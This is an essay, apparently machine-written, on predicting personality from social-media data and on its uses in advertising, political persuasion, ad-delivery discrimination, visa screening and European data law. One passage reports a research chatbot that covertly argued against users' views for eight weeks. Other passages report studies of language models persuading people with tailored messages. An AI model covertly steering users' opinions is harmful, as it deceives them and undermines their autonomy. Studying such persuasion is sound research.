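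Marengo and Montag conclude that predictions from Facebook data are not accurate enough to assess individuals, though they may be useful for groups. That seems right for personality, and the problem is worse when the person acting on the prediction is not harmed by its mistakes. If an employer rejects every applicant whom a model with a correlation of 0.30 places in the less conscientious half, about 40 of every 100 rejected applicants belong in the more conscientious half. The employer may still benefit, because its hires will on average be slightly more conscientious than the applicants as a whole, but those 40 applicants lose the chance of a job because the model misclassified them.

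## Whether predicted traits make persuasion more effective

A political campaign can tolerate many wrong guesses about individual voters if its messages work better on average. Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy formed in December 2013, offered American campaigns advertising based on voters' predicted personalities. Strong evidence shows how the company got its data, but there is very little evidence on whether using the data changed anyone's vote.

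### How a quiz app reached tens of millions of people

According to the complaint in the FTC's *In the Matter of Cambridge Analytica, LLC* (2019), the company became interested after learning that researchers at the University of Cambridge could predict personality from Facebook Likes. It then made an agreement with Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at the university who already had a Facebook app. Facebook had announced in April 2014 that new apps could no longer collect data about users' friends, but existing apps like Kogan's could continue for another year.

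Kogan set up a company, which signed a contract with Cambridge Analytica's parent, SCL Elections, in June 2014. A survey firm then recruited Americans and paid them a few dollars to answer questions and let the app read their Facebook profiles. Half of them at first refused to give the app access, so Kogan and Cambridge Analytica added a promise that it would not download their names "or any other identifiable information". But the app collected each person's Facebook ID, which leads to their profile.

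Kogan trained models on the survey takers' answers and Likes, then applied them to their friends, who had not taken the survey. He generally wanted at least 10 Likes before trusting a score. The app also collected the friends' names, birth dates and cities, so Kogan and the company could match the scores to voter records. Besides personality, the models predicted political party, voting frequency and views on controversial issues.

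The FTC counted 250,000 to 270,000 American app users and 50 to 65 million of their friends, or roughly 200 per user. At least 30 million of the people affected were identifiable Americans. Facebook estimated that up to 87 million people were affected worldwide.

Later in 2019 the FTC ruled that Cambridge Analytica had deceived the people who used the app. The company was bankrupt by then and did not respond, while Kogan and the former chief executive, Alexander Nix, settled. The false promise was made only to the app's users, and more than 99% of the people affected were their friends, who were never asked for permission.

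### What investigators found in the company's files

Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (2020), examined 31 servers, 42 computers and more than 300,000 documents. It told Parliament in a letter that most of the company's methods were "well recognised processes using commonly available technology", such as free software libraries.

Cambridge Analytica advertised more than 5,000 data points on each of 230 million American adults, which the ICO thought was probably an exaggeration. The largest files the ICO described held about 3,000 data points on 100 million people and about 500 on 160 million, mostly bought from commercial suppliers. The ICO also thought the models were probably much less accurate for new people than for those in the training data. Some of the company's own staff doubted the predictions and worried about what its leaders were saying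 in public.

The ICO suspected that campaigns had used some of the Facebook data or the resulting scores, including in the 2016 US presidential election, but it could not trace particular data to a particular campaign. It ruled out any role for Kogan's data in the Brexit referendum because the data he had passed to the company concerned American voters. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* lists Vote Leave, the official campaign to leave the European Union, among the company's clients, but the ICO found only some early enquiries about UK Independence Party data and a little work on that party's membership list for a different group, Leave.EU. The listing may come from confusion with AggregateIQ, a Canadian firm that placed advertisements for both Vote Leave and SCL.

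The official findings are strong evidence of deceptive data collection and an attempt at psychological targeting, but they do not show whether, or how well, the advertisements worked. The ICO's letter describes no test in which the company withheld the advertisements from a random group of voters. Even if the campaign succeeded, personality scores might have contributed little, since the company also had voter files and consumer data.

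### Advertisements for introverts and extraverts

*Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017) reports the best-known field test of the idea, three Facebook campaigns that reached more than 3.7 million people. Facebook did not let advertisers select users by personality, so the researchers used the myPersonality data to find Likes that were more common among introverts or extraverts, and targeted people associated with those Likes. For example, "Stargate" and "Computers" indicated introversion, and "Making People Laugh" indicated extraversion.

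One campaign advertised a beauty retailer to British women aged 18 to 40. Designers made five advertisements to appeal to introverts and five to appeal to extraverts, and the researchers targeted both audiences with both sets.

| Audience | Advertisement | Women reached | Purchases | Purchases per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introverts | For introverts | 762,197 | 121 | 15.9 |
| Introverts | For extraverts | 762,218 | 62 | 8.1 |
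| Extraverts | For extraverts | 814,308 | 117 | 14.4 |
| Extraverts | For introverts | 791,270 | 90 | 11.4 |

Women who saw a matching advertisement were 54% more likely to buy something. That is about one extra purchase for every 19,000 women reached. Matching made no difference to clicks.

A campaign for a crossword app matched its advertisements to people's openness instead and reached 84,176 people. Matching raised clicks by 38% and installations by 31%, but the gain in installations came from people low in openness. Among those high in openness, 0.48% installed the app after the matching advertisement and 0.54% after the mismatched one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

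Both campaigns compared a matching message with a mismatched one. An advertiser who knows nothing about personality would use an advertisement meant for everybody rather than deliberately show introverts one designed for extraverts, so the 54% probably overstates the value of personality data. Only the campaign for a mobile puzzle game used the company's ordinary text as the comparison. The game's players tended to be introverted, and a calmer text ("Phew! Hard day? How about a puzzle to wind down with?") got 30% more clicks and 15% more installations. These gains are smaller, and may have come partly from better writing.

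Matz and colleagues regard their results as conservative because they targeted each person on a single Like. The Likes they used to identify introverts were weak evidence, since people who had them scored on average only 0.2 standard deviations below the mean for extraversion.

### Who Facebook chose to show them to

Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson objected in *Field studies of psychologically targeted ads face threats to internal validity* (2018) that these field studies were not randomised experiments. The researchers chose the audience for each advertisement, but Facebook chose which members of that audience saw it, using a system designed to reach the people most likely to respond. Braun and Schwartz (2021) call the resulting difference between the groups "divergent delivery".

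An invented example shows how this could look like persuasion. Suppose frequent shoppers buy at a rate of 20 per 100,000 and everyone else at a rate of 5, whichever advertisement they see. If frequent shoppers make up 60% of the people who see the matching advertisement and 40% of those who see the mismatched one, the purchase rates will be 14 and 11 per 100,000. The matching advertisement will appear 27% more effective, although neither had any influence.

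Matz and colleagues replied that Facebook's optimisation was highly unlikely to explain their findings. In their favour, matched advertisements did better in both audiences of the beauty campaign. To produce this result, Facebook's system would have had to find better customers for the introverted advertisements among introverts and for the extraverted ones among extraverts. If it had found better customers for only one set of advertisements, that set would have done better in both audiences. The effect had also remained when the researchers controlled for age in the beauty campaign, and for age and gender in the crossword campaign.

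But a system that learns separately from each combination could produce that pattern, and age and gender are only two of the many things Facebook knows about its users. The effect may still be real, but the design can't establish its size or rule out selection. Braun and Schwartz (2024) explain that platforms have little incentive to let advertisers separate the effect of an advertisement's content from the choice of viewers, so outsiders can't easily settle the question by running another campaign of the same kind.

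The evidence that ordinary targeting gets clicks is clearer. In *Social media advertising loads as prices*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to replace targeted advertisements with untargeted ones for an experiment with 1,810 Facebook users, and clicks fell sharply. This shows the value of matching advertisements to people's interests, for example by offering running shoes to runners, but it doesn't show that a message fitted to someone's personality can sell them something they would otherwise have refused.

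### When a language model writes the message

A language model can write a different message for every recipient at almost no cost, and researchers can assign the messages at random, which avoids the problem with Facebook's delivery. The results are mixed. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) found that messages ChatGPT had tailored to people's psychological profiles were more influential than unpersonalised ones, in experiments with 1,788 people in total.

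*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) lists a 2024 study by Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts, who gave GPT-4 people's demographic and political details, among those that found no gain. In *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion*, Petrova (2026) describes a study that also found highly customised messages did no better than a single basic argument.

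The most quoted positive figure comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), in which the model debated people online. The odds of persuasion were 81.2% higher for GPT-4 with demographic information about its opponent than for human debaters without it. This difference combines the effect of the information with the effect of replacing a person with GPT-4, but *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites it as showing that personalisation raises the odds by that amount.

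The largest test is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). In three experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed a political issue with one of 19 language models and rated their agreement with a statement about it from 0 to 100 before and after. Some models were given the person's initial rating and their reasons for it, in their own words. Others had also been trained on examples that included nine facts such as age, gender and party. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points to the persuasive effect, and no method added more than one point.

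Other choices mattered much more. Telling the model to supply facts and evidence raised its effect from 8.3 points to 10.6. A conversation was 41 to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message, although the study Petrova describes found no advantage for conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) later compared models with champion debaters, using the prompt that asks for information. The models moved opinion by 4.6 points more than the debaters. This advantage disappeared when the researchers limited a model to messages of human length, sent at human speed, against debaters who had by then received extra coaching. A model can thus be very persuasive without a psychological profile of its target.

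### Why the results differ

Studies disagree partly because they measure different outcomes. People can find a message more persuasive without changing their minds. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes experiments on charitable giving in which a chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality changed people's trust and empathy but had no consistent effect on donations.

The measured benefit of tailoring also depends on the comparison message. In the donation experiments from *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, messages tailored to the wrong kind of person consistently did worse than generic ones, while correctly tailored messages beat generic ones in only one of two studies. This supports the suspicion that part of the gap between matched and mismatched advertisements in the Facebook campaigns came from the mismatched ones doing badly.

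It also means that errors in the predicted trait are costly. If a share q of people get the right version, the average gain over a generic message is

gain = q × g − (1 − q) × l

where g is the benefit of a match and l the loss from a mismatch. Suppose that each is one percentage point. The 2013 predictions from Likes put about 64% of people on the correct side of the median for openness, so the gain shrinks from 1 point to 0.28. Experiments that take people's traits from a questionnaire avoid most of this loss, but an advertiser who infers them from Likes does not.

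A trait is also a poor guide to what someone thinks about a particular policy. Knowing that a voter is introverted may help with the tone of a message about rail fares, but knowing that she opposes a subsidy because of its cost shows the persuader which objection to answer. People may well explain such views in conversation. This could be why giving the model participants' views in advance added so little in the 2025 experiments, since even the unpersonalised models could learn them within a few exchanges.

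However, conversations about politics are rare outside experiments. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a general-purpose chatbot and randomly assigned 3,160 regular users to different versions. One version covertly argued against each user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally. After eight weeks, it had moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for a single openly persuasive conversation that another group had at the end. On a yes-or-no version of the question, the shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points, and the 1-point shift was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

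The covert chatbot seldom had a chance to bring up basic income. After five weeks, only a third of its users had seen the subject mentioned, and 40% never did, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the platform. If the covert arguments affected only the other 60%, the effect on them was about 0.057, less than a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. The experiment is the best evidence so far on hidden persuasion in everyday use, although it did not test personality targeting. It suggests that results from paid conversations overstate the danger.

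### Influence through a weakness the target does not know about

The moral objection to psychological targeting doesn't depend on it being unusually effective. *Online reading habits can reveal personality traits* says that tailoring messages to people's personalities without their awareness or control is arguably manipulative. A British parliamentary committee, quoted in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, objected to campaigning that plays "to the fears and the prejudices of people". Matz and colleagues give a stronger example, in which a casino advertises to people whose traits are associated with pathological gambling.

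The casino chooses these people because they find it hard to resist gambling, and the advertisement gives them no better reason to gamble than anyone else has. They also don't know why they are seeing it. A shop assistant may notice a customer's anxiety and exploit it, but the customer can see the assistant watching. Someone who has told nobody about their gambling problem has no reason to suspect that an advertiser has inferred it.

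Some tailoring exploits no weakness, such as a calmer advertisement for a puzzle game. Matz and colleagues point out that the same technique could direct people with early signs of depression to help. The objection is strongest when the persuader uses a vulnerability, hides this from the target and acts against the target's interests. The experiments on beauty products, games and political arguments did not test that combination, so the casino example is plausible but undocumented.

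Telling people about the targeting may not be enough to protect them. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, showed people political advertisements matched to their personality, some with a pop-up warning. The matched advertisements kept a persuasive advantage even with the warning. This result suggests that the messages do not depend on secrecy to work, though a warning still gives people a chance to object.

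Small average effects also leave the question open, because they can hide large effects on a few people. Suppose a million people see a casino's advertisement, and 10,000 of them are prone to addiction. If the advertisement leads 1,000 of those 10,000 into heavy gambling and affects no one else, the average effect is 0.1 percentage points. The trial by Velez and colleagues could not have detected a shift that small, because the margin of error on its yes-or-no question was nearly 3 points either way. But the average would be the same if 1,000 people who were not prone to addiction each placed one small bet and stopped. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to measure the effect separately among vulnerable people, which for gambling would mean exposing some of them to the harm.

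## Exposure, exclusion and surveillance

A prediction can harm people without persuading them of anything. It can expose a secret if it is correct, or lead someone to act on false information if it is wrong. People who think they are being watched may also change what they say, even if nobody makes a prediction about them. More accurate models would make fewer mistakes, but they would also expose more secrets and would not help people who had already stopped posting because they felt watched.

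Citron and Solove's *Privacy Harms* (2022) sorts harms into seven types: physical, economic, reputational and psychological harm, loss of autonomy, discrimination, and damage to relationships. A single exposed secret can cause several of these. Citron and Solove argue that courts often overlook privacy harms because each of millions of people loses very little, or because the damage may come years later, when someone combines the data with other information. *Beyond the Legal Lens* (2025) objects that typologies like this one come from American case law, and that people experience privacy harms very differently.

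### Whether an inference takes anything from a person

Some lawyers and philosophers deny that an inference from lawfully obtained data is a harm. In a case that Citron and Solove discuss, cardholders sued American Express for profiling them by their spending and using the profiles for marketing. An Illinois appeals court ruled in 1995 that the company had created the value of its lists by sorting and combining names, and had not deprived the cardholders of any value their names had. James Cooper and Joshua Wright make a related point about a hypothetical app that improperly shares records of when people use their ovens. In their view, disappointing users' expectations in this way is not always a privacy harm.

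The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson argued more generally in 1975 that knowing something about a person does not violate their right to privacy, although spying on them to learn it can. On this view, an analyst who infers a man's sexual orientation from his public Likes does not violate that right, and neither does a neighbour who guesses it from the flag in his window. Benedict Rumbold and James Wilson replied in 2019 that making a fact public does not mean giving up the claim to keep private what others can infer from it.

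The American Express ruling is narrower than it seems, because the cardholders claimed to have lost something with a market price. A man whose family throws him out after an accurate guess about him suffers a harm unrelated to the market value of his name. Thomson's argument is stronger, but it defends making the inference, not what people do with it. Calo, in *Boundaries of Privacy Harm*, separates privacy violations from privacy harms and argues that either can occur without the other. An accurate guess that nobody reads may be wrong in principle, but it leaves the person no worse off until someone uses it, so the most important evidence is about how people use these guesses.

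### Secrets that came out

The best documented cases of exposure involve facts obtained without a model. Amy Boyer's killer bought her work address from Docusearch, a data broker, which had hired someone to telephone her and trick her into revealing it. The address was correct, and its disclosure led to her death. Citron and Solove cite the case because New Hampshire's highest court ruled that a broker has a duty of care towards the people whose information it sells.

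Sexual orientation has also been exposed through data. In July 2021 the general secretary of the US Conference of Catholic Bishops resigned as The Pillar, a Catholic news site, prepared to report regular use of the gay dating app Grindr on his phone. The site had obtained commercially available app data without names and linked one device to him by its location history. This was re-identification followed by ordinary human reasoning, not statistical inference from other people's behaviour.

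Authorities that persecute gay people have mostly used simpler methods than predictive models. Human Rights Watch reported in 2023 that security forces in several countries in the Middle East and North Africa had found people through fake profiles on dating apps and searched their phones for evidence. An officer who can arrange a meeting or unlock a phone has little use for a model that is wrong about most of the men it flags. A model would be more useful for listing whom to approach first, and the studies of Likes and faces suggest that it could do this. No well-documented case of a government using a model this way has come to light, but any government that did so would have every reason to keep it secret.

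The evidence on health is similar. Grindr shared its users' HIV status with analytics firms, and some users told the press that they would no longer state it on any dating app. Grindr did not need to infer this information because users had entered it themselves. Citron and Solove also warn that employers and health insurers can get data from period-tracking apps, which could lead to denied promotions or higher premiums. The risk is plausible, but they do not identify a woman to whom this happened.

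### Mistakes that people acted on

In 2011 a car dealer in California refused to sell Sergio Ramirez a car because his credit report matched his name to one on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. TransUnion, the credit bureau, had compared only first and last names. Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people with similar alerts, and in 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that only the 1,853 whose reports had reached a business could claim damages for the false alerts in federal court. The Court found no concrete injury to the others because their alerts had stayed in TransUnion's files.

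Unlike the Ramirez case, which involved neither social media nor machine learning, the arrest of a Palestinian construction worker in October 2017 involved both. He had posted a photograph of himself beside a bulldozer on Facebook with the Arabic for "good morning", which Facebook's automatic translation rendered in Hebrew as "attack them". Israeli police held him for several hours, and according to the newspaper Haaretz, no Arabic-speaking officer had read the post before the arrest. The software had mistranslated a sentence rather than predicted a trait, but officers treated its output as a fact about the man's intentions, which is the failure that critics of profiling fear.

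New tools could make such mistakes more convincing. Lacsina's *This AI can search the web and piece together your life* describes InquiryIQ, a prototype from the facial recognition company Clearview AI. After a possible face match, it searches the web for the person's aliases, employers, addresses and associates. If the match is wrong, the investigator could get a detailed profile of an unrelated person. Clearview said in September 2026 that it had not released the tool to police and that a human would have to verify the results.

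### Who sees advertisements for jobs and homes

Machine learning was central to the best measured case of exclusion. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica showed that advertisers could prevent Facebook users with particular "ethnic affinities" from seeing housing advertisements. Facebook later removed such options, but Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, suspected that Facebook's own system for choosing who sees an advertisement could have a similar effect even if the advertiser excluded nobody.

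The researchers spent more than $8,500 on hundreds of advertisements and gave the ads they compared identical target audiences. Facebook did not report viewers' race, so they used voter records to build audiences in which a viewer's region indicated their race.

| Advertisement | Who saw it |
|---|---|
| Jobs in the lumber industry | 90% men, 72% white |
| Supermarket cashier jobs | 85% women |
| Jobs at taxi companies | 75% Black |

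At the extremes, housing advertisements with the same targeting and budget reached audiences that ranged from about 51% to over 72% Black.

The researchers then tested whether viewers' clicks had caused the differences. They made stereotypically male and female images more than 98% transparent, so that a person saw only a white square while a program could still read the picture. Facebook still delivered the advertisements to different audiences. Viewers couldn't have been reacting to the pictures, so Facebook's software must have classified the images and predicted who would find them relevant. The audience for the same advertisement also changed with its budget, from over 55% men on a very low budget to under 45% men on a high one, apparently because other advertisers bid more to reach women.

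A platform might attribute the skew to fewer women being qualified for some jobs. To account for this, *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (2021) paired jobs that required similar qualifications but had different proportions of men and women in their existing workforces, such as delivery driving for two companies. Facebook's ad delivery followed the existing imbalance, but the researchers found no such skew on LinkedIn. *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (2024) extended the method to race and college ads.

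These audits are strong evidence because the researchers controlled everything except the platform's choices. But they measured who saw the advertisements, not who lost a job or a home as a result. A woman who never saw the lumber advertisement might have found the same job elsewhere, or might not have wanted it. The audits also do not show that Facebook labelled anyone by race, because a model that predicts clicks can separate groups through proxies, as in the earlier example of halal groceries.

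### What the settlement with Meta changed

In June 2022, the US Department of Justice sued Meta and immediately settled what it called its first case challenging algorithmic bias under the Fair Housing Act. Meta denied wrongdoing, according to Claims Journal (2022), but paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the most the law allowed. It also stopped offering housing advertisers a tool for finding users similar to their existing customers, and agreed to build what the department calls the Variance Reduction System.

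The system compares an advertisement's actual audience with the audience that was eligible to see it:

variance = ½ Σ |eligible share − delivered share|

The sum is over demographic groups, and both shares are shares of impressions, where an impression is one display of an advertisement to a user. Suppose men and women each account for half of the eligible impressions, but 60% of this advertisement's impressions go to women. The variance is then ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1, so the system would have to move 10% of the impressions from women to men. It does this by raising or lowering the advertiser's bid for particular users. Among housing advertisements with at least 1,000 impressions, Meta had to keep the variance below 10% for 91.7% of them by gender and 81% by race.

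Meta's remedy for discriminatory predictions uses the gender in users' profiles but estimates their race from surname and postcode. It therefore depends on predicting a sensitive attribute, although the component that adjusts ad bids does not receive any individual's race or gender.

Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, ran the first independent test by buying the same advertisements with and without the system. The system reduced the variance, but each advertisement reached fewer people for the same money. The formula also has a loophole, because it counts impressions rather than people. If an advertisement has reached 600 men and 400 women once each, Meta could satisfy the formula by showing it 200 more times among the same 400 women, without reaching any more women. Imana and colleagues show that the terms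 permit this, but not that Meta did it. Their alternative, which splits the advertiser's budget between groups, reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, at a lower cost.

Meta voluntarily extended the system to job and credit advertisements, and later to cover age as well as gender and race, according to *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025). An outside reviewer checks compliance, but Meta pays the reviewer and supplies the figures. The Department of Justice said court oversight would run until 27 June 2026.

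### Employers, insurers and lenders

The best evidence on individual hiring decisions is a field experiment by Alessandro Acquisti and Christina Fong, published in 2020 as *An Experiment in Hiring Discrimination via Online Social Networks*. They sent applications from invented candidates to more than 4,000 American employers. The applications did not mention religion or sexual orientation, but an employer who looked up the candidate could find a social media profile that indicated one or the other.

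A minority of employers appear to have searched for the candidates online. The gay candidate got as many interview invitations as the straight one. The Muslim candidate got 13% fewer than the Christian one. This gap was not statistically significant nationally, but it was larger and significant in Republican areas. The national average may understate discrimination by the employers who searched. If a quarter of all employers searched and only they discriminated, a 13% average gap would mean that they invited the Muslim candidate about half as often as the Christian one.

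The employers in this experiment read what the candidates had disclosed, so the experiment does not show that anyone rejects applicants because of a predicted trait. Evidence of that would be hard to find because, as Citron and Solove point out, applicants scored by a hiring service cannot know that their score relied on intimate information.

In 2016, the British insurer Admiral planned to offer first-time drivers a discount if their Facebook posts and Likes suggested a conscientious personality. Short, concrete sentences and arrangements to meet at a specific time would have counted in a driver's favour. Facebook blocked the plan just before its launch because the company's rules forbade using Facebook data to decide who was eligible for a service. The case shows that an insurer saw commercial value in predicting personality, but it is not evidence that any driver paid more because of such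 a prediction.

Lenders have a similar incentive. Tobias Berg and colleagues studied about 250,000 purchases at a German online shop that let customers pay later. Traces such as a customer's device type and email provider predicted default with an AUC of 0.70, compared with 0.68 for a credit bureau's score. The shop used these traces in its lending decisions. However, they came from its own website, and good evidence on lenders' use of social media profiles is much harder to find.

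### Screening visa holders and migrants

The US government has gone further than the employers and insurers in these examples, because it openly acts on what people post. Three labour unions challenged its screening in court in October 2025. Their *Supplemented Amended Complaint* (2026) gives the plaintiffs' side, but it cites published orders and leaked cables for most of the rules it describes.

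| Date | Rule |
|---|---|
| January 2025 | Executive order to ensure that foreigners in the country do not bear "hostile attitudes" towards its citizens, culture or government |
| May 2025 | Trial of wider social media checks on visa applicants going to Harvard |
| June 2025 | Extension to all student and exchange visas |
| December 2025 | Extension to skilled workers on H-1B visas and their families |
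| March 2026 | Guidance that officers may refuse a green card over political posts, such as criticism of Israel |

In August 2026 the Daily Signal, a conservative news site, reported on a memo that extended the checks to foreign journalists and some Canadian and Mexican professionals, and required them to open their accounts to officials. The State Department neither confirmed nor denied the memo, according to Prokerala's *US defends wider social media visa checks*. The Express Tribune's *US to vet social media of foreign journalists applying for visas* (2026) reports that a spokesperson told Reuters the checks ensure applicants are eligible under US law. The immigration service says its purpose is to find risks to national security and public safety, but it has also said that benefits should not go to people who "despise the country".

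On 14 October 2025 the State Department announced that it had revoked six people's visas over comments about the murder of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk, and published examples of what they had written.

The role of machine learning is less clear. The complaint quotes a report by the news site Axios that the State Department's "Catch and Revoke" programme includes AI-assisted reviews of tens of thousands of student visa holders' accounts. It also cites a purchasing document in which the immigration enforcement agency ICE justified buying tools from Penlink on the grounds that manual searches could not find the same patterns. Another source it cites is a 2023 news report about a tool that detects "sentiment and emotion". That tool infers feelings from posts, but the six people lost their visas for opinions they had stated. ICE also relied on human sources. Peter Hatch, an ICE official,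 testified in July 2025 that many of the names his analysts investigated came from Canary Mission, a website that profiles critics of Israel.

Software that searches for rare offenders would also flag many innocent people. If it wrongly flagged only 1% of America's 1.5 million foreign students, that would be about 15,000 people. Nobody has published how many people the government has wrongly flagged.

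Courts have disagreed about whether such cases can proceed. In June 2025 a federal appeals court threw out two documentary film organisations' challenge to the rule that visa applicants must disclose their social media accounts. It held that winning would not necessarily remedy the organisations' injuries, according to Bloomberg Law's *DC Circuit Nixes Suit Over Social Media Review for Visa Seekers* (2025). Three months later a judge in Massachusetts ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by targeting foreign students and academics for deportation over pro-Palestinian speech. In July 2026 another judge ruled against a policy of denying visas to people who research disinformation or moderate online content, according to Techdirt.

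On 1 October 2026, Judge Alvin Hellerstein refused to dismiss the unions' suit. He found that they had standing, the right to bring the case, according to the docket published by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. He did not decide whether their allegations were true.

Even less is known about intelligence agencies. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, published in November 2026 and focused on Britain, concludes that the agencies can "likely" use AI to analyse sentiment and map relationships. The organisation inferred this from leaks, procurement notices and public statements, so the conclusion is an informed guess about capability, not a record of harm.

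### What people stop saying

The unions allege that members have deleted accounts, stopped posting, given up leadership roles and avoided union elections. They also say some US citizens keep quiet to protect foreign relatives and colleagues. These are claims by a party to a lawsuit, but the behaviour would be a reasonable response to official warnings. In April 2025 the immigration service wrote on X that "EVERYONE should be on notice" and that its social media vetting "never stops".

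Lawyers call this a chilling effect, and American courts have been reluctant to treat it as an injury. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), a case about army surveillance of civilians, the Supreme Court held that a "subjective chill" was not enough without a specific present harm or the threat of a specific future one. The visa revocations make it easier for the unions to point to such a threat.

Jonathon Penney made one of the best-known attempts to measure the chilling effect of surveillance. His 2016 study compared monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects before and after June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency. Views fell by nearly 30%, although reading the articles was legal. The timing fits a chilling effect, but exposure to the revelations was not randomized, and other changes in the news may have contributed to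 the fall.

Experiments can assign the warning at random, but they usually measure only what people say they would do. In another 2016 study, Elizabeth Stoycheff reminded some of about 250 Americans that the government monitors online activity, then asked the whole group how willing they would be to comment on an invented Facebook post about US air strikes. The reminder made people less willing to comment when they thought most others disagreed with them, mainly among those who considered the surveillance justified. People with a visa at stake have much more to lose than either study's subjects, so the effect on them could well be larger.

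Neither study concerned automated prediction, which may affect people differently. People can avoid certain subjects if they fear that an official will read their posts, but they don't know what to avoid if they fear that a model will infer their views from harmless traces. They might then withdraw altogether or give up trying to hide. No good measurement shows which response is more common.

### How well documented each harm is

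| Harm | Evidence | Role of machine prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Skewed delivery of job and housing advertisements | Documented | Central |
| Loss of a visa over posted opinions | Documented | May help find the posts |
| Exposure of sexual orientation through app data or fake profiles | Documented | None needed |
| Refusal of a sale or arrest because of a false match or translation | Documented | None in one case, machine translation in the other |
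| Less reading about sensitive subjects after news of surveillance | Documented, cause uncertain | None shown |
| Jobs or homes lost because of skewed advertisements | Plausible but unmeasured | Central |
| Rejection by an employer, insurer or lender over a trait predicted from social media | Plausible but unmeasured | Central |
| Self-censorship caused specifically by automated profiling | Plausible but unmeasured | Central |
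| A government using Likes or photographs to find gay people | Hypothetical | Central |

The exclusion harms deserve more weight than the lack of confirmed victims suggests, because rejected applicants see only the rejection, not the reasons for it. The surveillance harm remains hypothetical because, although the technical parts exist, there is no public evidence that any government has combined them for this purpose.

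## What the law protects when data are inferred

Privacy law mostly regulates data that people provide. A company that asks for a birth date must usually explain why, have a legal ground for using it and keep it secure. Much of the harm from profiling arises later, when a company infers something new from data it already holds. When a shopper buys unscented lotion, for example, Target records the purchase. Rules about that record do not determine whether Target may infer that she is pregnant, or whether she may see and dispute that inference.

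European law covers inferences in principle, and courts have spent years working out how it applies. The United States has no general federal privacy statute, so Americans' protection depends on the state, the type of business and what the company promised.

### What the GDPR requires

The GDPR applies to any information relating to an identifiable person, so it covers guesses about a named user as well as facts the user typed in. It defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates aspects of a person, such as their health, interests, reliability or behaviour. Profiling is legal if the company has one of six grounds for it. Platforms have relied on consent, on a contract that requires the processing, and on a "legitimate interest" that the user's own interests do not override.

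Special category data get stricter treatment. Article 9 of the GDPR bans their use, with exceptions that include explicit consent and data the person has "manifestly made public". The maximum fine for a breach is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

People also have rights over their data, but most of these work less well for inferences.

| Right | How it applies to an inference |
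|---|---|
| Access (Article 15) | Covers inferences, but companies can cite trade secrets |
| Correction (Article 16) | Simple for a wrong birth date, hard for a probability |
| Deletion (Article 17) | Only on certain grounds, such as withdrawn consent |
| Taking data elsewhere (Article 20) | Only data the person provided |
| Objection (Article 21) | Absolute against profiling for direct marketing, otherwise weighed against the company's interests |
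| Automated decisions (Article 22) | Limits fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects |

The GDPR also exempts purely personal or household activity. It may therefore not apply to a man who uses a language model to profile his former partner and keeps the result to himself, although other laws, such as those on stalking, may apply. The GDPR does not cover truly anonymous data either, so training a model on such data can be lawful even if later using the model on a named person is not.

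### When a clue counts as sensitive data

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) first directly considered indirect clues to sexual orientation in *OT* (case C-184/20), which did not involve machine learning. Lithuanian law required people who received public funds to declare their interests, and the state published parts of the declarations online, including details of a "spouse, cohabitee or partner". According to Inside Privacy's *Special category data by inference*, the applicant had failed to file a declaration and was challenging the resulting sanction. The declaration had no field for sexual orientation, but readers could deduce it from a partner's name.

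In August 2022 the Court ruled that publishing the name counted as processing special category data. Pinsent Masons' *EU court* explains that the ruling covers any data that can reveal a sensitive trait through comparison or deduction. Article 9 had been unclear on this because it covers data "revealing" political opinions or religion but data "concerning" health or sexual orientation. This could be read to mean that indirect clues count for politics but not for orientation. According to the law firm Wiggin, the Court rejected this reading because it would treat some kinds of sensitive data differently from others and would not fit the GDPR as a whole.

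In *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (C-252/21), the CJEU applied the same approach to a platform. Germany's competition authority had ordered Facebook in 2019 to stop combining users' account data with data from other services, websites and apps without the users' consent. Some of those sites were for gay dating, political parties or health. The CJEU ruled in July 2023 that Facebook processes special category data if a record of such a visit reveals a sensitive trait, even if the information is wrong or Facebook didn't want it. If Facebook collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them, the ban on processing special category data applies to the whole set.

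The Court also held that visiting a website does not make the visit "manifestly public". Clicking a Like button makes the click public in this sense only if the user has knowingly chosen settings that show it to an unlimited number of people. This makes it harder for a company to defend profiling by saying that users had published their Likes. The ruling left Meta little choice but to ask for consent to personalised advertising, because the Court doubted that the company could justify it as part of the contract and held that legitimate interest was not enough.

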